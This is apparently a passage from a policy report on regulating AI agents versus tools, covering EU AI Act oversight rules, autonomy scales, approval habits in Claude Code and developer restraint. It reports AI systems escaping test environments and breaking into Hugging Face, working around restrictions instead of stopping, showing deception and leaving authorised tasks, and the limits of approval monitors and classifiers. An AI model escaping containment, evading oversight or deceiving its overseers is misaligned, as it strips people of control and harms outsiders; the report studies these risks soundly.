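Norway and Finland can be compared without waiting for another war. If the threat from Russia grows and Norway stays in the treaty, that will be evidence that governments have some choice in how they respond to a rival. If the threat recedes and the five states rejoin, the norm will have survived the emergency, but it won't have protected the people it was meant to protect while the emergency lasted.

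For nuclear weapons, the best evidence of why leaders showed restraint may be in the archives. Soviet leaders rejected a fully automatic version of Perimeter during an intense rivalry, though no treaty prohibited it. If their records show that they feared losing command or destroying their own country by mistake, self-interest is enough to explain the decision. If the records show that advisers thought automation would make the Soviet Union safer, and that leaders refused it because it endangered everyone else, they would be much stronger evidence of restraint for others' sake.

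## Whether a rule can tell an AI tool from an AI agent

A software change might be enough to let the US Army's Spider munitions fire without an operator. Most older rules avoid this problem because they rely on something an inspector can see. A railway inspector can count the people in a cab, and anyone can check whether a defibrillator has a shock button. A law that allowed AI tools but restricted AI agents would need a similar test. The closest equivalent is to count the actions that take effect without a person's approval, but changing one software setting can alter that number.

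The European Union's AI Act does not define "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that this was deliberate, because legislators did not want to rewrite the definition whenever the technology changed. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes the boundary between agents and other AI as "blurry and still evolving".

### One model in three setups

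An AI agent combines a model, which turns text into more text, with software that sends the model requests and acts on its replies. Permissions determine which accounts and files that software can reach, and the user's settings determine when it must stop and ask. Autonomy depends on the whole system, so someone can increase it without changing the model.

Suppose a company uses the same model for hiring in three different ways:

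- Answers only: a recruiter pastes in applications and asks which candidates fit the job best. The recruiter then does everything else.
- Approval of each step: the software lets the model read applications, book interviews and write rejection emails, but the recruiter must click "approve" before each booking or email goes out.
- Approvals off: the recruiter ticks a box marked "don't ask again", and the software sends the emails by itself.

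Four kinds of rule might distinguish an AI tool from an AI agent. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems by how much of the program the model controls. Feng and colleagues grade them by the user's role. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems, and another part of the Act treats the computing power used to train a model as a sign of risk.

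| Rule | Answers only | Approval of each step | Approvals off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues' scale | Lowest level | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent |
| Feng and colleagues' scale | Level 1 | Unclear | Level 5, if the recruiter can only watch or stop it |
| Article 14 | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Training computation | Same result | Same result | Same result |

The recruiter's tick in the box changes the rating only on the scale based on the user's role, and that scale is hard to apply to the setup before the tick.

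### Grading by who controls the program

Mitchell and colleagues' scale has five levels. At the first, the program displays what the model writes. At the second, the model's answer determines which of several paths the program takes. At the third, the model chooses a software function and its inputs, and at the fourth it also decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the fifth, the model writes new code and runs it. They argue that nobody should develop fifth-level systems, because complete freedom to write and run code could let these systems override human control.

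An auditor who can read the program could apply most of this scale without watching anyone use it, though the paper does not specify an auditor. The definitions describe what the developer has let the model decide and do not mention approvals, so they apply in the same way whether or not a recruiter checks each email.

A firm could also technically comply by giving the model a fixed list of functions that includes a very general one. If that function runs any command it receives, the model can use it to write and run new programs, even though the developer wrote every function on the list. To catch this, an auditor would have to judge how much each function can do.

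### Grading by what the user does

On Feng and colleagues' scale, a level 4 agent involves its user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At level 5, the user can read the agent's logs and shut it down but cannot otherwise intervene. The approval setup is hard to place because the agent plans the work, as at level 4, but asks permission for every action, as at level 1.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the evaluator METR, certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence that the agent stays within that level, and the certifier would run its own private tests. Any change to the agent's tools or surroundings could invalidate the certificate. Giving the agent a tool for editing a database, for example, would require renewing the certificate.

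A system's autonomy can change while its model stays the same. Certificate renewal addresses this only if somebody reports the change. If 5% of certified agents had unreported changes to their tools or settings each month, about 46% would no longer match their certificates after a year.

The proposed test lets capability affect an agent's autonomy level, although the scale was supposed to exclude it. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then the tester adds human help until it succeeds, and its level depends on the least help it needs. An incompetent agent that sends emails without asking would fail alone, so it could get a lower autonomy grade than a competent agent with the same permissions. A safety rule needs to be based on what an agent does when nobody helps it, including when it does the job badly.

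The easiest way to comply with the rule in form only would be to replace the human approver with an AI, because Feng and colleagues define a "user" as a person or another AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine, later with a second AI agent as its "CEO". With the CEO and better oversight tools, it did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters. A rule meant to keep people in charge would have to specify a human approver.

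Some companies may adopt the levels even if no law requires it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading agents that organisations build for their own use, applies them and cites the levels of driving automation as a precedent for regulation. But driving levels do not limit how much a machine does. For example, Mercedes's newest Level 2 system does more than its Level 3 system did.

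### What Article 14 requires, and when

The European Commission's *Article 14* applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it, and the provider must help them stay aware of automation bias. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

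The article therefore requires more oversight of more autonomous systems but sets no upper limit on autonomy. Sharma and Pursiainen point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation.

Autonomy also does not determine which systems count as high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 state that human involvement does not affect the classification, because it does not change a system's purpose. The hiring system is therefore high-risk in all three setups. By contrast, an agent that summarises internal documents may be subject to few requirements under the Act, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*. Classifying systems by purpose is a sensible way to protect job applicants, since a biased ranking can harm them whoever sends the rejection,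 but it does not distinguish tools from agents.

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A design on sale before its deadline can stay on sale without new duties until its maker changes it significantly. A hiring product launched in November 2027 with a "don't ask again" box could probably keep the box, and a customer ticking it later would probably not count as a change to the design.

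For most listed uses, the provider assesses its own system before selling it, and only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. National authorities supervise the systems afterwards. The Commission's AI Office supervises them instead in most cases where the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it.

This arrangement leaves several ways to comply in form only. Gardhouse and colleagues find that providers must build in oversight measures or tell customers which ones to adopt, but the Act does not clearly require customers to adopt them. Customers do have to assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. A hiring company could meet those duties with the approval box unticked.

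Requiring more approvals does not necessarily help. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that having a person review everything an agent does could satisfy the wording of Article 14 but would undermine its aim. If an agent proposed 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day, one reviewer would have about 14 seconds for each, and people who approve things all day also lose attention. The duty concerning automation bias is also hard to enforce, according to *Automation bias in the AI Act*. A provider can show that it warned users about the bias, but the warning may not have changed how they work.

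A stop button has limits too. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an automatic shutdown requires someone to foresee what should trigger it, and that undoing an agent's work requires a safe state to return to. Stopping the hiring agent does not recall the rejection emails it has already sent. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that overseers who only react to an agent will not be effective enough and also need measures prepared in advance.

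One part of Article 14 does require a minimum number of people. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another biometric feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. An inspector can check for two names on each record, much as a railway inspector checks for a two-person crew. The rule still can't ensure that both people looked carefully. Governments can also exempt police and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

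### Computing power as a stand-in

The Act puts general-purpose models into a stricter category if their training used more than 10^25 operations, as Nannini and colleagues explain. The Commission can also add models below that level. Computation is attractive to regulators because it depends on hardware and time, so the AI Office could check a developer's figure against its chips and electricity bills. For example, 10,000 chips each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

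But the threshold can't distinguish the three hiring setups by autonomy, because they all use the same trained model. A limit on computation per second, such as the one Aguirre proposes alongside his three properties, wouldn't distinguish them either, because the model computes just as fast when it writes an email that needs approval as when it writes one that doesn't. A developer could also stop training just below the training threshold, at 9 × 10^24 operations, and give the model enough tools to work unattended all day.

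The threshold is more useful for choosing which models to examine. Developers who follow a voluntary code of practice must test models in the stricter category with tools attached, as they would work inside an agent, and assess the risk of losing control of them. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code gives little guidance on stopping or supervising agents once they are in use.

### Narrow uses with trained operators

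A workable line is easiest to draw where a system has a short list of possible actions and a trained person is responsible for them. Sharma and Pursiainen show how this could work in critical infrastructure:

| Task | Role of people |
|---|---|
| Balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds | None in routine operation, within limits set beforehand |
| Predictive maintenance | An operator watches and can take over |
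| Restoring service after a failure | An operator must approve the action first |
| Managing a major crisis | Managers set the goals and limits |

They consider the difference between the middle two tasks crucial. In maintenance, the machine acts unless someone objects, while in restoring service it can't act until someone approves. An inspector could test whether approval is required by withholding it and seeing whether the power comes back on. The grid company is also easy to find, and it can keep records of which operator approved each action.

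A licence strengthens such a rule because a regulator can check whether a qualified person approved a prescription or a switching operation, and can discipline anyone who approved one without reviewing it. The rule does not depend on whether the software counts as an "agent".

Sharma and Pursiainen draw on existing research and standards and have not tested their scheme on a working grid. They expect one system to use several kinds of oversight at once, or to switch between them. An inspector would therefore have to check each function separately, because a single label for the whole system would hide the differences.

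### General-purpose models

A model that can do almost anything is much harder to classify as a tool or an agent. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate a multi-step agent with two lines of code that keep carrying out the next step as long as the model outputs a signal to continue. A real agent needs more software than that, but a customer can write it. A developer that sells only a question-answering model can forbid customers to build agents with it and watch for signs that they have done so. It has no such control over a model that people can download and run themselves.

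A system's purpose can change as easily as its autonomy. AAIF gives the example of a document summariser that could become high-risk if someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. The Commission's draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly and consistently excludes high-risk uses, and a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) adds that linked systems count as one if they jointly influence a decision. This prevents a firm from avoiding the high-risk category by splitting an agent into harmless-looking parts.

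Under these guidelines, inspectors can examine contracts, instructions and advertisements, so Wilson Sonsini advises providers to word them carefully. But these documents describe the use the provider intended, and a customer may use the product differently.

A law therefore cannot reliably sort general-purpose models into tools and agents before anyone uses them. The same applies to Scientist AI, whose predictor could become part of an agent if other software acted on its answers. A law could instead regulate particular actions. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin with a complete list of an agent's external actions, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, and enforce its permissions outside the model. In the hiring example, the email server could block any rejection sent without a code that only the recruiter has, regardless of the agent's settings.

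A rule of this kind works where an institution controls the point at which an action takes effect, as a bank does with payments or a pharmacy with drugs. It does much less about a person who runs an agent on a home computer and lets it post messages or write software. It also does not help if the recruiter gives the agent the code. The rule could keep people in charge of certain decisions, but it would be far from enough to keep AI in general a tool.

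### An audit of the working system

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists some basic checks, including whether an operator can take control at any time and whether the system records its actions. These establish that controls exist. To find out whether a person really decides, an auditor would need to test the system as its users have installed it:

1. Withhold every approval and count the actions that take effect anyway. If none of 3,000 attempts succeeds, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000.
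2. Try to switch approvals off as an ordinary user, as an administrator and by instructing the model to do it.
3. Plant harmful actions among the real ones and count how many the approver rejects.
4. Return unannounced after updates and repeat the tests.

The same visits could show whether a legal line between tools and agents is workable. Two teams of auditors would independently label 100 installed systems, half of them narrow and half general-purpose. Simple agreement would be misleading, because two teams that each called half the systems agents at random would still agree 50% of the time. A standard correction is

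κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If the teams agreed on 96% of the narrow systems and 60% of the general-purpose ones, κ would be 0.92 for the first group and only 0.2 for the second. Regulators could then defend the line in narrow uses, but in general-purpose ones a company's legal duties would depend largely on which team visited it. High agreement in both groups would count against the view that general-purpose systems have no workable line, provided that most of the labels were still correct when the auditors came back six months later.

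## Whether buyers, insurers and developers are holding AI agents back now

Many AI agents in use today no longer wait for human approval before they act. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped making human approval the default for most subscribers in Claude Code, its programming agent. Another AI system now checks each action instead. But many businesses still let their agents only look things up. Customers' caution, liability and developers' own rules all restrain AI agents to some degree, but the agents are improving much faster than airliners or trains ever did.

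### How fast the pressure is growing

The evaluator METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% success rate on it. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, or eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with tasks that would take people far longer and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

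Newsroom America reports that AI models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

RAND's growth estimates described imaginary economies, whereas AI companies now publish records of what agents do at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* appeared in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished researchers' tasks without human help:

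| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better agents may not explain the whole rise. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

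Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on METR's benchmark greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He extrapolates from the benchmark that September's best models should complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times his estimate from OpenAI's internal records, about 12 minutes. Some of the gap may come from tasks that were impossible as set, an objection Naam discusses.

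The 80% figure matters more than the 50% one to a firm deciding whether to drop human approval, since an agent that fails half the time needs someone to catch its failures. While agents need that check, keeping a person is ordinary good management and is consistent with Gwern's argument. But the share of work that needs rescuing is falling within months, and the agents are already valuable. In response to a hypothetical survey question, OpenAI's median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep them. That figure reflects the value of having agents at all. Nobody has measured the extra value of letting them act without approval as directly.

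### What users do with the approval button

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on the company's own records of Claude Code use, has the best evidence on approval habits. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

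Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that these users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Sharma and Pursiainen considered the difference between these two kinds of supervision crucial in power grids.

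The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparison also covers only people who joined after 19 September 2025. Those who had reached 750 sessions by February were using the tool about five times a day or more, and may have been keener on automation from the start.

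Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, a looser standard than approval of each action, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% of those on complex ones, so they were more often absent where mistakes are harder to spot. These figures may miss later reviews inside customers' own systems. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, before Anthropic changed its default.

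### Why Anthropic replaced the human approver

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change by reporting that users approved 97% of permission requests and began 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks off. In auto mode, an AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those it finds too risky. Claude then usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval if Claude can't make progress.

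Anthropic compared people with the classifier in a coding study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Bainbridge's account of bored operators predicts this decline, and Mitchell and colleagues had warned of approval fatigue without a measurement of this kind.

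People caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The testers worked on practice projects, where a disaster would not have affected them, so owners of real code might look more carefully. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

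Because customers share the classifier, someone who discovers a command that it wrongly allows can use that command against all of them, whereas inattentive users make different mistakes. After changes suggested by the safety group Apollo Research, the classifier still missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks designed to defeat it.

Anthropic asked whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". US regulators use a similar test for one-person trains, but a public agency judges the evidence in those cases. Anthropic sells auto mode, and it also chose the standard, ran or commissioned the tests and made the decision. It compared its classifier with tired people rather than with reviewers who practise regularly and face planted errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Anthropic may well be right about typical users, but it could have compared the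 classifier with a better human check.

In the same records, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions, which suggests that people still contribute when they review plans. A person who decides on the plan while software checks the steps may keep more real control than one who approves each step. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service.

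Firms have a reason to remove approvals. Business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. If the whole gain came from no longer waiting for a person to approve actions, that waiting had taken up about a fifth of the time. Adopters may already have been unusually productive, but the difference is large enough to tempt any firm whose rivals have switched. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps too.

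### Companies that still require approval

Surveys of buyers show more caution than Anthropic's records do. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) found that in July, all of the wholesale firms, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms surveyed limited AI agents to looking up information. These companies use agents much as Karnofsky imagined people using tools.

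IT departments are more ambitious. The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026) reproduces a press release from Riverbed, which sells network-monitoring software. It reports that 90% of organisations plan to pursue IT systems that run themselves, but 77% require human approval. Pogorelec's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) says that 77% hesitate to let AI act without approval. If both figures describe the same answers, the difference in wording matters, because a manager who hesitates to let AI act without approval may still allow it.

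Other surveys find more autonomy. Over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI can act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in approval and control (Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026)). A survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and Oxford Economics found that 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions (EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026)). Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. The surveys' questions differ too much to combine the answers into one rate. A company whose agents can restart servers on their own but need approval to issue refunds could truthfully tell one researcher that its agents act alone and another that it requires approval.

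*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports VentureBeat surveys that put the same question to organisations deploying autonomous agents in July and August. In July, 75% either allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, without human review, or were preparing to allow them within a year. In August, 56% did. Even if each survey had only 50 respondents, chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop, but a different mix of companies could. The 56% also includes firms that were only preparing to allow such changes.

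Companies have practical reasons for caution. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey in which about two-thirds of enterprises had seen an agent exceed its intended role. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and technology workers, in which 82% were worried about agents' accuracy and security. An agent that deletes a company's database hurts mainly that company, so λ in the decision rule is close to one and the company has reason to be careful even without a regulator. It has much less reason to protect outsiders, such as a job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects.

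This caution will last only as long as agents make damaging mistakes, unless something else supports it. None of these surveys measures what companies give up by requiring approval, and a few months of caution about a new product is normal. Employees also may not follow the policy. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because repeated permission requests were leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

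### Insurance exclusions and the California suit

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover, the insurance that pays when a business injures outsiders or damages their property. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them offer their own exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Insurers fear many losses occurring together. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an agent's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

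An uninsured firm has more reason to be careful, but an exclusion for all generative AI does not specifically reward human approval. A company loses its cover whether an employee checks every email the AI drafts or the AI sends them alone. Suppose that an agent issuing refunds alone would cause $40,000 a year in harm that insurance would normally cover, and that supervision would cut this to $25,000 but cost $60,000. Without insurance, the firm would be spending $60,000 to save $15,000 in claims. It might stop using AI for refunds, but if it continues, it will probably do so without the supervisor.

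An insurer could change this by charging less when a person has to approve an agent's risky actions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, audits them against its own standard before covering them. Such an insurer could require human approval as a condition of cover, though after Anthropic's experiment it might well prefer a classifier.

Lawsuits can restrain developers more directly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. According to EconoTimes, the state says OpenAI's agents escaped test environments in at least 80 incidents, and it wants a court order requiring safeguards.

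An order would add to k, the cost of letting agents run without controls, and would not depend on any victim deciding to sue. But the case is about agents that escaped their developer's control, not agents that customers deliberately allowed to act alone. Neither a win nor a loss for OpenAI would necessarily require any company to restore human approval. The suit came four months after the attack, so it cannot have caused the precautions OpenAI took over the summer, although the prospect of a suit might have.

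### What developers have limited

Developers have announced several limits of their own. Some restrict what an agent may do, while others only postpone a product.

| Decision | What it restricts | Cost to the developer | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's draft code of conduct | How its own models behave when people or rules stand in their way | None yet | Due to guide development from 2027 |
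| Anthropic's ban on live internet access in internal evaluations | What agents can reach during tests | Less realistic tests | Since October 2026 |
| OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack | When training of its newest models continues | Lost research time | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Which model customers can buy | Sales of one model | About a month, until its successor's release |
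| Anthropic's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons | What the military may do with Claude | Government business | Beyond the Pentagon's deadline |

Microsoft's draft code is the strictest as written. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported in September 2026. A model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. But Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, so the company had given up nothing. Even if the code took effect, it would not require a person to approve ordinary actions.

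Anthropic suspended live internet access in internal tests after Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, says that in most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The suspension does limit autonomy, but only in these tests, which become somewhat less realistic. Customers' agents can still use the internet, so Anthropic loses no sales.

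OpenAI gave up more with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release because the model fell short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Delaying a product until it meets a standard is responsible, but the firm still ends up selling an agent, and customers could use the earlier GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

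OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) shows how easily researchers can switch to other models when one is restricted. After the Hugging Face attack, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but greater use of other models offset about 85% of the decline. Those figures imply that total computing in the affected research fell by only about 2%. The restriction therefore barely slowed research, though it may still have reduced the danger from Astra.

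Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI had released a new model three days earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Even if Pachocki is entirely sincere, his company would have little to gain by slowing down alone, which is the position Schelling's hockey players were in.

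### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

The most expensive limit came from a military contract. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later demanded the right to use their models for any lawful purpose, and gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He accepted most military uses but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" for them, and that Anthropic had offered to help with research to make it more reliable. His position on these weapons resembles an equivalence test, because better evidence could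 end the restraint.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its business with defence contractors too. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

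A rival, OpenAI, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. The contract wording it published bars the military from using its system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, and its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not explicitly require a person to approve each attack. Axios had reported that xAI accepted the broader demand for any lawful use. AI models are easier to replace than Aurora's trucks were, although the phase-out period suggests that even the military could not switch immediately.

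This is the best example of a developer holding back, judged by how much it risked. Anthropic risked losing a large customer and receiving a damaging official label, and gave safety as its reason. It was also rich enough to take the risk, and later in the year it completed what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster stock offering. It is less clear that Anthropic turned down a workable alternative, since neither side had shown that Claude could run an autonomous weapon. The refusal also bound only Anthropic, so it could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons without ensuring that people stayed in control of those weapons.

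### Two readings of the same evidence

People who believe that restraint can last have a reasonable case. According to Anthropic, agents could already work alone for longer than most people let them. Whole industries allow them only to look things up. VentureBeat's surveys suggest that companies became more cautious during a summer when agents were improving. Insurers are withdrawing cover, a state is suing, and one developer defied its own government over a limit on autonomy.

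The competing explanation is that companies keep people involved because AI agents are new and still unreliable, and will stop once the agents are reliable. Programming is the best test so far, because agents are most capable and most widely used there. One developer has already stopped requiring human approval by default for programming agents, which strongly supports the competition view. But Anthropic's experiment suggests that the approval provided little safety, so its removal doesn't show that firms would give up a human check that worked.

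Company records could separate the two explanations. If checking an action costs w, a mistake costs the firm L, and the reviewer catches a share c of mistakes, then approval pays for itself only when the agent's error rate is above

w / (c × L)

With w = $3 and L = $500, a reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes is worth paying if the agent errs on more than about 0.7% of actions. For a reviewer who catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, the threshold is about 4.4%. A firm that drops approvals as soon as its agents' error rate falls below the threshold is acting on its own costs, but one that keeps an effective reviewer well beyond that point to protect people outside the company is holding back.

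Anthropic plans to make auto mode the default for large businesses too, though administrators can turn it off for their whole organisation. The company could provide a quicker test by publishing how many large businesses restore human approval, and how many still have it a year later, by industry. If hospitals and banks kept human approval while software firms dropped it, regulation or liability would be a likely reason. If nearly everyone accepted the new default, the caution that managers express in surveys would be weak evidence that businesses are holding agents back.
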